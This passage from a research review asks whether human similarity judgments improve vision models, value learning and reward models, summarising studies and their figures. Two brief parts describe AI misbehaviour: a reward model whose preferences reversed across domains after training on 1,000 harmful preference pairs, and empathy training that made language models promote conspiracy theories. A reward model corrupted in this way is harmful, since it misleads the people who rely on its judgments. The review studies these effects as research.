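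Students that learned from random triplets did much worse at one-shot learning than students that learned from triplets based on the teacher's clusters. Triplets with two photographs from one ImageNet category and one from another worked just as well as the cluster-based ones. Where category labels already exist, they can therefore be used instead of the clusters to choose triplets.

### Different kinds of similarity help with different tasks

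In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied a finer kind of similarity, which depends on features such as scene layout, the subject's position and camera angle. The human judgments come from the NIGHTS data set. According to *Beginning with You* (2025), NIGHTS has about 20,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two variations, and people say which variation looks more like the reference.

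Models trained on these judgments got better at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same item and outlining the objects in an image, according to the summary in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025). Sundaram and colleagues found that performance mostly stayed the same on more specialized material, such as medical images.

The gain in counting contrasts with the gLocal study, where the naive transform seemed to discard the number of objects. In NIGHTS, people compare nearly identical images, so their answers depend on small differences, and training has to preserve those differences. When people compare random THINGS objects, their answers usually depend on the broad kind of object. Both data sets contain human similarity judgments, but training on them changes a model in different ways. A robot's designer faces the same choice when picking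 which paths to show people.

*Beginning with You* trains CLIP's image network on the NIGHTS answers before training it on images and captions, and reports better representations as a result. This fits a suggestion by Muttenthaler and colleagues that training on captions determines which images are close together but may leave the global arrangement mostly unchanged.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives another reason not to treat alignment as a single quantity. It compared several vision models and found that those that agreed with people about broad categories were also easier for people to interpret, but agreement about fine visual detail showed no significant relationship with interpretability. A project that reported only one of these alignment scores would have reached a different conclusion depending on which it chose. The study did not measure generalization.

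### Accurate models that see less like people

More accurate vision models aren't necessarily more human-like. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that making ImageNet models larger raised their accuracy but didn't consistently bring them closer to human similarity judgments. One of the large ImageNet models in the AligNet study matched human choices on only 34.8% of THINGS triplets, where guessing would match 33.3%. But on the Levels triplets with two photographs from one category and one from another, it matched the majority choice 93.7% of the time. The model could tell categories apart well, but it didn't represent the relationships between them the way people do.

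For low-level similarity, accuracy and alignment can even move in opposite directions. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) drew on a public collection of over 50,000 vision transformers, the type of network behind most current vision models, and compared the models with human ratings of 25 images, each distorted in 24 ways at five levels of severity. An aligned model should place the distorted image far from the original when people see a large change.

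Overall, models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately agreed less with people about distortions. Larger models also agreed less with people, as did models that had seen each training image more often. Stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced agreement too.

This makes sense if recognizing an object means ignoring distortions. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a good classifier should represent it almost the same way as the sharp one, even though anyone can see the blur. Similarly, people notice the mug's color, but it doesn't affect where the robot should put the mug. But the study measured accuracy only on ImageNet, so it doesn't show whether the less human-like models also did better out of distribution.

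### The same budget spent on ordinary labels

Neither gLocal nor AligNet was compared with a model that received an equal budget of ordinary labels. The gLocal experiments compared human triplets with no triplets or wrong ones, and the AligNet experiments compared teachers with and without human triplets. Both sets of experiments show that similarity judgments can improve a pretrained model, but not that collecting them is the best use of an annotator's time.

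Collecting the 4.70 million answers in THINGS would take over 10,000 hours and cost about £122,000 at the Levels study's rate of about eight seconds and 2.6 pence per answer. If a category label cost the same as a triplet answer, the same money would be enough to label every ImageNet training photograph more than three times.

In a few-shot test, the alternative to collecting triplets is collecting more labels, and that takes far fewer human answers. Going from five labeled examples per category to ten in CIFAR-100 takes only 500 more labels. Even if the triplets saved that many labels on each new task, which is more than any of these results demonstrates, they would have to be used on 9,400 tasks to save as many labels as there are triplets. That is conceivable for a public data set, because anyone can reuse the answers, and the AligNet researchers have released their aligned models. A household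 collecting its own triplets could not realistically reuse them on that many tasks.

NIGHTS shows that useful judgments can cost far less. With one answer per triplet, its 20,000 triplets would cost about £520 at the same rate. A fair test would compare them with £520 worth of labels for the tasks that improved. A person can count the objects in a photograph in a few seconds, but outlining every object takes much longer, so similarity judgments might be worth buying for outlining but not for counting.

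## Whether human-like representations help machines learn human values

The vision studies measured recognition, so they did not test whether a human-like representation helps a machine learn what people value. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using written descriptions of everyday actions.

One example is an assistant that gets feedback from its owner as it acts. If it steals candy and the owner objects, it should also avoid other actions the owner would consider harmful, without having to try each one. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar to stealing candy.

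### Fifty actions and ten values

Wynn and colleagues drew 50 situations at random from the "Justice" part of ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, and rewrote them as actions an assistant could choose. They include harmless actions, such as buying coffee at a local cafe, and harmful ones, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or demanding a car from an orphanage.

Two groups of 200 online participants then rated the actions:

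- The first group rated how similar pairs of actions were, from 0 to 100. Each person rated 140 pairs, so each of the 1,225 possible pairs received more than 20 ratings.
- The second group rated the actions on ten values, such as morality, honesty and enjoyability, with 20 people for each value.

These were similarity ratings rather than triplets, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths had found that the two give almost the same ordering.

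The learner got its representation from one of 20 language models. Sixteen turn a text into a list of numbers, and the researchers computed the distances between the lists. The other four, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated how related two actions were. Both methods produced a table of similarities, called a kernel. The learner predicted an action's value from the rewards it had received for similar actions. As in SIRL, the representation was frozen.

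Each run had two phases:

1. **Personalization.** The learner could use 25 of the 50 actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose from ten of them and received a reward close to the average human rating.
2. **Generalization.** It did the same task with the other 25 actions, but without learning anything more.

The researchers recorded the average reward and the number of bad actions (those people had rated below 50). They ran the experiment 100 times for each language model and checked whether the results improved with representational alignment, measured as the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ones. This correlation ranged from only 0.06 to 0.40.

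### Which similarities matter most

Wynn and colleagues first worked out what to expect, using a learner that treats similarity as covariance, the degree to which it expects two actions' scores to rise and fall together. With two training actions, equally similar to one new action, it predicts

new score = c_new × (y₁ + y₂) / (v + c_train)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the scores of the training actions, v is the variance of each, c_train is the covariance between them, and c_new is the covariance of each with the new action's score.

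Suppose the owner has given stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver a badness score of 1 each. The new action is picking up illegal items at the post office. The variance is 1, and a learner with the owner's similarities has a c_train of 0.2 and a c_new of 0.6. The table shows its prediction, followed by those of two learners that each get one similarity wrong by 0.3:

| Learner's similarities | Calculation | Predicted badness |
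|---|---|---|
| Same as the owner's | 0.6 × 2 / 1.2 | 1.0 |
| New action seems less like the training actions | 0.3 × 2 / 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Training actions seem more like each other | 0.6 × 2 / 1.5 | 0.8 |

The second learner only weakly connects what it has learned to the new action. The third makes that connection but treats the two training scores as partly redundant, so it gives them less weight. The same mistake of 0.3 changes the second learner's prediction by 0.5 and the third's by 0.2. With more training actions and further simplifying assumptions, Wynn and colleagues also conclude that similarities between old and new actions matter more than similarities among the old ones.

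This calculation measures error against the prediction of a learner with human similarities, not against the owner's real opinion. If the owner gives the new action a badness of 0.2, the human-like learner is wrong by 0.8 and the second learner by 0.3. The formula therefore relies on the assumption that similarity is a good guide to value, which the peanut example gave reason to doubt.

The simulations that accompany the theory have the same limitation. A program computed the "human" similarities from the moral scores and then corrupted them by varying amounts. Over more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner, the correlation between alignment and reward was 0.65 to 0.75. Below a certain level of alignment, the learners did worse than one that ignored similarity.

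### Results with human ratings

In the experiment with real ratings, separate groups of people judged similarity and value, so it doesn't depend on that assumption. The table gives the correlations from the paper's appendix between alignment and each result. If human-like similarities help, alignment should correlate positively with reward and negatively with bad actions.

| Value | Reward, personalization | Reward, generalization | Bad actions, personalization | Bad actions, generalization |
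|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.14 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.22 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
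| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.22 |

For nine of the ten values, learners with more human-like similarities earned more reward on new actions and chose fewer bad ones. The relationship was usually weaker during personalization, probably because a learner can try all 25 actions within its 1,000 rounds.

The formula's prediction also held. For morality, agreement with people about the similarities between old and new actions had a correlation of 0.77 with reward in generalization, compared with 0.50 for agreement about the old actions alone.

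The evidence that alignment makes learning safer is more mixed. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, the more aligned learners chose more bad actions during personalization. Wynn and colleagues found that these learners chose more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near 0. That is a reasonable defense, but it also means their main measure of harm was poor.

Difficulty was the exception, as more aligned learners were no better at picking out challenging actions among the new ones (a correlation of −0.241, reported as not statistically significant). Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. Another possibility is that people don't compare actions by how hard they are. Starting a cafe and getting divorced may both be difficult, but few people would call them similar. Difficulty would then be like the peanuts, a property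 that people can easily judge but that hardly affects their similarity answers.

The paper's significance tests warrant some caution. They count correlations as small as 0.13 as significant (p < 0.0001), which is impossible with only 20 data points, one per language model, so they must have treated the roughly 2,000 runs as separate data points. By that standard, the correlation of −0.241 for difficulty would also be significant, which would mean that human-like similarities made learning about difficulty worse. But runs that use the same language model have the same similarities, so they aren't independent evidence about alignment. The ten values aren't independent either, since people who call an action immoral will probably also say that it lacks integrity.

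### Whether the human-like similarities caused the gain

GPT-4 was the language model most aligned with people, but it is also far more capable than the older text models. Two further experiments address whether alignment itself made the difference.

In one experiment, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of the human ratings into each model's similarities. Every model improved significantly on every measure. Only the similarities changed, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations.

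The other was a control in which the reward was simply the number of characters in the action's description, scaled from 0 to 100. The researchers compared human similarities with similarities based only on text length:

| What the learner had to learn | Similarities used | Reward, personalization | Reward, generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Human | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Morality | Text length | 44.1 | 51.6 |
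| Text length | Human | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

During personalization, each kind of similarity worked best for its own task, as expected. But in generalization, human similarities did slightly better even at predicting text length. Wynn and colleagues found that the length-based learner did very badly on some splits of the actions into old and new, though it usually matched or beat the human similarities at predicting length. The control therefore gives clear support only in the personalization phase.

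Text length is also a weak baseline for learning morality, as it was for difficulty, where human similarities scored 66.2 on new actions and text length scored 42.6. A stronger test would compare human similarities with a representation learned from the same number of preference labels.

### New actions, but not new kinds of action

The researchers split the 50 actions at random, so the 25 held-out actions came from the same distribution as the training actions. A learner trained on unreasonable demands would probably be tested on more of them. The experiment doesn't show how it would handle other kinds of actions, such as medical decisions.

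The "personalization" phase also based its reward on the average ratings of 20 people rather than one person's ratings, so the study can't show whether human-like similarities would help a robot adapt to an individual.

The similarity method also required many more answers, with 28,000 similarity ratings from the first group. Having 20 people rate the 25 new actions directly takes 500 answers for each value. Even if the similarity ratings made those answers unnecessary, they would reduce the total only if they were used for more than 56 values. A project could use fewer raters per pair, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of actions.

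The experiment that mixed in human ratings also used people's similarity judgments about the new actions. An assistant won't have those judgments when it meets an unfamiliar action. It would need a model that learns from people's judgments about some actions and then judges other actions as people would, and the experiment didn't train one.

The researchers also let nine chatbot models choose actions directly, after showing them the rewards for their earlier choices. The worst averaged 2.9 immoral actions, and most averaged fewer than one. That left little room for alignment to help, and the correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1.

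### When people act on a simpler picture

Wynn and colleagues asked people to state their values. An assistant may instead have to infer a person's values from their actions, which also requires knowing how that person sees the situation. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied this using construals, the simplified pictures of a situation that people plan with. A construal leaves out details to save mental effort, sometimes including details that matter.

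In their example, Alice wants coffee. She likes a bakery much better than a fast food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

To see how an observer could do better, suppose that half of all people prefer the bakery, and that half of each group know about the unlocked building. There are then four equally common kinds of people:

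| Prefers | Knows the building is unlocked | Choice if the bakery is in the courtyard | Choice if the bakery is on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | Bakery | Bakery |
| Bakery | No | Fast food | Bakery |
| Fast food | Yes | Fast food | Fast food |
| Fast food | No | Fast food | Fast food |

When Alice chooses fast food, three of the four rows still fit, so there is a one in three chance that she prefers the bakery. If she later goes to a bakery on the street, only the second row fits both choices, so the observer knows that she prefers the bakery and hadn't noticed it when she chose fast food.

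The general method is Bayesian inference over both unknowns at once:

P(values, construal | path) ∝ P(path | values, construal) × P(values, construal)

Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from their behavior, leaves out the construal and assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on how much this can cost:

loss ≤ γ × R / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

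R is the largest possible reward, γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay, and the mismatch measures how inaccurately the person predicts an action's results. If γ is 0.9, R is 1 and the person thinks an open door is locked, the mismatch is 2 and the limit is 180. But in that case total rewards can differ by at most 20, so the formula allows a large loss but doesn't show that one will occur.

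The researchers therefore tested the idea in a gridworld, a simple maze of squares, with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks in between. Some blocks had notches that the simulated walkers could pass through, but some walkers didn't notice the notches and treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, a walker who preferred pink didn't notice the notches and could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes.

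The standard method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, because they had gone there twice. The method that also inferred the walker's construal gave the correct answer, pink. When walkers did notice the notches, the two methods did equally well.

### How people interpret the same paths

Rane and colleagues then showed the paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had noticed the notches and which goal they preferred. These are the shares who named the preferred goal correctly:

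| Walker | Correct |
|---|---|
| Noticed the notches, preferred pink | 99% |
| Didn't notice, preferred pink | 70% |
| Noticed the notches, preferred yellow | 98% |
| Didn't notice, preferred yellow | 98% |

People's answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the method that inferred construals and at 0.757 with those of the standard method. Each correlation rests on only four cases, so the share of correct answers in the hard case is more informative. The instructions told participants that the notches were hard to see, that some walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that walkers always chose their favorite goal if it seemed accessible. The study therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when they know to consider it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

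The experiments collected no similarity judgments, and the researchers wrote the two possible construals into the program by hand. The work therefore shows a drawback of ignoring the concepts that people use, but not a benefit of learning those concepts from triplets. Triplets might help in principle, because someone who doesn't notice notches would pair two blocks of the same size and color even if only one had a notch, while someone who does notice them might not.

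The remedy also differs from the similarity-first plan. The robot should keep its own, more accurate representation of the doors and use Alice's only to interpret her choices. If it adopted hers, it would treat the bakery as out of reach too. The same applies to preference labels. If the mug's owner picks a path over the laptop because they haven't noticed it under some papers, the robot should not learn that they want coffee carried over the laptop.

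Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, applied the idea to driving. They simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice, then used the standard method to explain the driving by adding a bonus for crossing ice. The closest-matching driver with this bonus sometimes failed to reach its destination, and it mostly avoided one of two icy patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. Wrongly assuming that the driver liked ice therefore couldn't fully reproduce the effect of not noticing it.

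The researchers also tried to recover drivers' habits of attention from their routes. This worked well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars usually attended to them, so the habit rarely showed in the route. In ten scenes taken from real traffic data, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover three other habits. But all the drivers were simulated, and the method was given their goals. With a real person, it would have to infer the goals as well as the habits of attention.

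### Predicting what else a lesson will change

Teaching a model one value may accidentally change others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues cite earlier work in which training language models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They asked whether developers could predict such side effects before training.

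One study used 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work. The researchers trained each of four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time and by two methods, which produced 392 models. One method used 5,000 example conversations per value, and the other used 4,000 preference pairs.

They then tested each trained model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted, with another language model as the judge. The score for each value is the share of the possible change that training produced. If a model acted on a value in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the score is 0.5, because the rate rose by half of the 40 points it could have risen. If the rate fell from 60% to 30%, the score is −0.5, because it fell by half of the 60 points it could have fallen.

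To predict these scores, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of representing a value. The simplest applies a text model to the value's written description. Others use activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. For example, a persona vector is the average activation for replies that support a value minus the average for replies that oppose it. If two values have persona vectors that point in similar directions, the model represents support for them in similar ways.

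For each pair of values, the researchers compared the similarity of the representations with how far training on one value spread to the other:

| Basis of similarity | Correlation with spread |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 0.05 |
| Model activations, best methods | 0.45 |
| Highest possible for any symmetric measure | 0.89 |

Similarity between two values is the same in both directions, so it can't correlate perfectly with how much training on one value affects the other, which depends on the direction. For example, training on honesty might affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

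Activations were a much better guide than descriptions, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. The result doesn't seem to depend on a particular model, because the four base models had very similar maps of the values.

Activations also helped predict another kind of generalization: whether models return to their trained values after a lapse. The researchers trained 64 models on six values each, then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation. Models were more likely to return to their values if the six had similar persona vectors (a correlation of 0.43). The similarity of the values' written descriptions was not significantly correlated with returning to them (0.12, p = 0.37).

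### Two meanings of "concepts predict behavior"

These results support the claim that a system's own concepts predict its behavior. What a model learns about one value tends to carry over to values it represents similarly. This fits the formula of Wynn and colleagues, in which a lesson about one action carries over to another in proportion to how similarly the learner represents the two.

These findings weaken the claim that a change in behavior will spread to values with similar definitions. Two values can be defined similarly and still respond differently to training, so a developer who groups values by their descriptions would learn almost nothing about the side effects of training.

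Neither result shows that human-like concepts lead to better behavior. Suppose the coffee robot represents paths only by trip time. If the owner rejects one eight-second path, the robot will avoid other paths that take about eight seconds. The similarities in the robot's representation predict this behavior perfectly, but they are useless to an owner who cares about height and the laptop. Liu and colleagues measured how well a model's representations predict what that model will do, whereas the similarity-first plan needs people's similarity judgments to predict what people would want.

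No person compared the values, so the poor result for descriptions isn't a failure of human judgment either. A text model compared the descriptions, and it had agreed only weakly with people (0.20) about the 50 actions in the study by Wynn and colleagues. Its predictions of how training spreads were much better when Liu and colleagues gave it examples of behavior instead of descriptions. If the same is true of people, a project should ask them which two of three behaviors are most alike, rather than which two of three principles. Someone would still have to check whether the answers predict how training spreads.

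Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, came closer to a human standard. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. They made a steering direction for each of 20 values and checked whether the directions formed the same circle.

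Directions computed from the difference between contrasting answers had correlations with the circle of up to 0.51. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a similar arrangement in a smaller model. But directions optimized to produce a given behavior did not significantly match the circle, even though they steered the chosen value about as well, so a human-like arrangement was not necessary for getting the target behavior.

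It did matter for the other values. When the directions matched the circle, steering toward one value also tended to strengthen its neighbors and weaken its opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues judged both the directions and their side effects against the same circle, so their results show that the side effects followed the theory but not whether people would approve of them. In the model they studied most closely, the best match with the circle fell from 0.51 to 0.33 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow people's requests.

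## Whether pretrained models already supply the representation

In the main studies, SIRL trained a small network from scratch, and RAPL adjusted the last layer of an encoder trained on photographs. An engineer starting today would more likely build the reward model on a large language model or a multimodal model that also handles images. Such a model may already represent what the triplets were meant to teach.

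### How closely language models match people

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, had 77 open models each answer 35,000 similarity triplets about 128 of the THINGS objects, such as "lion" and "banjo". They built a map of the objects from each model's answers, rotated and scaled it to fit the human map, and measured how much of the human map it explained.

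They then looked for properties of a model that went with a close match. Many of these properties vary together, so they tested each one alone and then all of them at once:

| Property of the model | Alone | With the others taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Closer match | Closer match (strongest predictor) |
| Wider internal layers | Closer match | Closer match |
| Longer maximum input | Closer match | Closer match |
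| More parameters | Closer match | No clear effect |
| More training text | Closer match | No clear effect |
| Training on images as well as text | No clear effect | Worse match |

A few model families have public versions from each stage of training. In these, the models' similarity judgments matched human judgments more closely after training on example answers, and also after direct preference optimization. Preference labels may therefore make similarity judgments more human-like as a side effect. But this evidence comes from only a few families, and the rest is correlational.

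Instruction tuning might also just make models better at answering questions. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) avoids this problem by examining the models' internal representations as well as their answers. The representations of even small models agreed well with human similarity judgments, and instruction-tuned models generally agreed better. Only the largest models agreed equally well with people when answering in words. A model can therefore fail a triplet question even though its representation contains the right answer.

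Instruction tuning doesn't help with every kind of concept. In the model that Abootorabi and colleagues studied most closely, it weakened the match with the human circle of values.

A model's general ability is also an imperfect guide to how well it matches human similarity judgments. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but some open models with much lower scores matched people better on the triplets. FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also did notably well. Everyday objects may be an easy case, because ordinary text contains plenty of evidence about which ones are alike, such as lions and tigers.

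Studies disagree about whether images help. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du et al. (2024) collected 4.7 million triplet answers from language and multimodal models. According to Xinhua (2025), the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's. Studdiford and colleagues found no such advantage, but they tested few multimodal models and showed them only words.

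### Where the match is weaker

A home robot needs to know how things look, feel and move, which is where language models are weakest. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The models' ratings were close to people's on properties such as emotion but less close on sensory and motor ones. In the paper's 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the researchers linked the improvement to GPT-4's training on images.

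A pretrained model can narrow this gap by learning from human judgments about how things feel and move. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) trained a model on people's sensorimotor ratings, which raised its average similarity to human ratings from 0.16 to 0.41. Training in a question-and-answer format hardly helped. The ratings were of single words rather than triplets.

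Robot paths are more like videos than words. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) compared models with people's odd-one-out judgments of social videos. A language model that read captions matched people's choices on 70.38% of triplets, and the best video model matched them on 68.48%. The captions explained 13.4% of the variation in human similarity, against a noise ceiling of 21.3%, so they missed more than a third of what a model could explain. A caption such as "a robot brings coffee to the table" would also leave out the mug's height.

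Language can cause trouble when its meaning isn't literal. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026), 211 students and several models rated sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. The sentences included idioms and slang such as "This food is gas." The researchers compared the average ratings for each type of sentence, then compared which sentences people rated alike with which ones the models rated alike.

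The two measures can give different results. Suppose people rate three slang sentences 9, 8 and 1 for how positive they are, and a model rates them 9, 1 and 8. Both sets of ratings average 6, but the first two sentences are close together in people's ratings and far apart in the model's.

The models matched people's average ratings better than they matched the similarity structure, particularly for idioms and Gen Z slang. GPT-4 came closest on both. Size made little difference among three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. However, the researchers calculated the similarity structure from the models' ratings rather than their internal representations, which may be more human-like than their answers, as *Cat, Rat, Meow* found.

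Newer models also differ from people on a wider range of psychological tasks. In *CogGym* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's answers explained 55% of the variation in human answers on text tasks, compared with 93% for the human reference. Answers from GPT-4o, which is about two years older, explained 52%.

### What preference training adds to a pretrained model

A reward model doesn't need to match the human representation exactly, as long as it can extract the features that matter. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested whether a simple classifier could read six properties of a chatbot's response, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, from a model's frozen representation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, averaged 75.2%. Two reward models from the same family averaged 77.9% and 79.6%, so most of the information was there before reward training.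 But the chat model's developers had already tuned it on preference data, so this doesn't show what pretraining achieves on its own.

Preference training can also remove information. UltraRM-13B, a reward model, scored higher than a Llama chat model of the same size on helpfulness (74.5% versus 61.3%) but lower on harmlessness (54.5% versus 78.1%). The two models didn't have identical starting points, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. But the result is what we would expect from the spill-proof laptop example if few of the reward model's labels depended on harm.

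Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, went further. They froze Qwen3-VL, a pretrained multimodal model, and learned only a linear formula for turning its internal numbers into a score. They trained the formula on real image captions paired with altered copies, such as one that changed a red fence to a blue one. Training used no human preference labels, but the researchers did use a labeled benchmark to choose which layer to read. With the largest version of Qwen3-VL, the formula scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o on one benchmark and about the same on two others.

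This is good evidence that a pretrained representation can supply the features for judging whether a caption is accurate, but the representation doesn't determine the reward. Two formulas trained on different halves of the altered captions did about equally well on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting invented details. A frozen representation also wasn't enough for every kind of data. With 15,000 curated preference pairs instead, training the whole model raised accuracy by 11 points.

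### GRAM and unlabeled text

If a pretrained model needs more preparation, human triplets are only one way to provide it. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, used unlabeled text. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, whereas GRAM reads two responses together and predicts which is better. It learns in two stages:

1. It learns to write two different responses to each prompt, without being told which is better.
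2. It learns from preference labels to answer "A" or "B".

The second stage also discourages overconfidence by treating each label as 90% certain. The loss is then lowest at a score gap of 2.2, whereas ordinary training keeps widening the gap.

The researchers trained several reward models on the same preference data, starting from the same Llama model. They tested them on held-out pairs from that data and on two other benchmarks:

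| Reward model | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Ordinary, with a penalty against overfitting | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Reads both responses, labels only | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so scores are comparable only within a column. The model that read both responses did worse than the ordinary one on held-out pairs but better on new data. Adding the unlabeled stage improved all three results.

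The same stage made it easier to learn a new task. With 5,000 preference labels about summaries, a model without the unlabeled stage was 56.5% accurate. GRAM reached 67.4% after training on 100,000 unlabeled examples that excluded summaries, and 74.7% when all the unlabeled examples were summaries. In another test, GRAM reached 75.6% with 3,000 labels, close to the 77.8% reached by a model trained on 92,000.

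Similarity triplets are supposed to provide the same benefit, a representation from which a few labels are enough. GRAM achieved this without any human answers beyond the preference labels. But the researchers adapted it to a new task, not to an individual such as the owner's sister, and didn't compare it with training on triplets.

### RMGAP and preferences stated in words

Zhou and Li built RMGAP, a benchmark of differing preferences, by generating four responses to each of 1,097 requests. The responses vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

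| Model | Right choice from two | Right choice from four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank the responses | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | – |

If the reward model's errors on pairs were independent, it would rank the right response above all three alternatives 34% of the time (0.70 cubed). It did so 49% of the time, so its mistakes cluster on particular requests. Language models wrote the prompts and the responses, and people inspected a random fifth of the data, so real users' requests might give different results.

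### Which failures triplets could fix

Reward models that fail on RMGAP probably do represent style, but they seem to lack a reliable link between a request and the style it calls for. Huo and colleagues could read verbosity from the Llama chat model with 79.1% accuracy and complexity with 89.1%. Reward models from the same family should therefore be able to tell a terse answer from a long one, yet they chose the wrong style in about a third of RMGAP's pairs.

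Preference labels for varied requests could teach that link, whereas triplets comparing responses would only confirm that terse answers resemble one another. More triplets also wouldn't resolve conflicts between training labels from people with different tastes if the labels didn't record who wanted what.

Similarity judgments are more likely to help with the inconsistency across paraphrases. People would presumably group two wordings of the same request together, and training could move them closer in the representation. But a developer can generate paraphrases automatically and train on those without asking anyone. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced certain words in the responses with random ones. Training on paraphrases might help with this weakness too.

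A clearer representation problem arises when preference training is too narrow. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on preference labels from a smaller one. The larger model often did well on held-out data from the same source but poorly on other data sets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness.

The researchers suspected that training had replaced generally useful features with ones specific to the source, so they added a penalty for moving the model's internal numbers away from their pretrained values. In one test on new data, this increased the larger model's lead over its teacher from 0.60 to 4.41 percentage points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but in one case the larger model still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on new data.

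*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) distinguishes damage to the representation from a mistaken preference. The researchers trained a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain, and its preferences reversed in seven others. Any narrow preference training moved sound and harmful responses closer together in the representation, but only harmful data then moved the harmful responses to the high-scoring side.

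Triplets could in principle counteract the first change by keeping the two kinds of response apart, but the penalty that Le and colleagues used takes less work because it relies on the model's own earlier representation. Triplets couldn't prevent the second change, because they don't indicate which kind of response is better.

### Training on people's visual judgments

Human judgments may also improve a pretrained model only on questions like the ones people answered. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), about 100 people judged whether block towers in 10,000 computer-generated images would fall. The researchers trained one multimodal model on these judgments and another on whether the towers would actually fall.

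They then measured how well each model agreed with people on new towers, on photographs of real towers, and on the related question of whether other blocks would fall if a red one weren't there. The table gives the agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Training data | New computer-generated towers | Photographs of real towers | Red block question |
|---|---|---|---|
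| True outcomes | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| People's judgments | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

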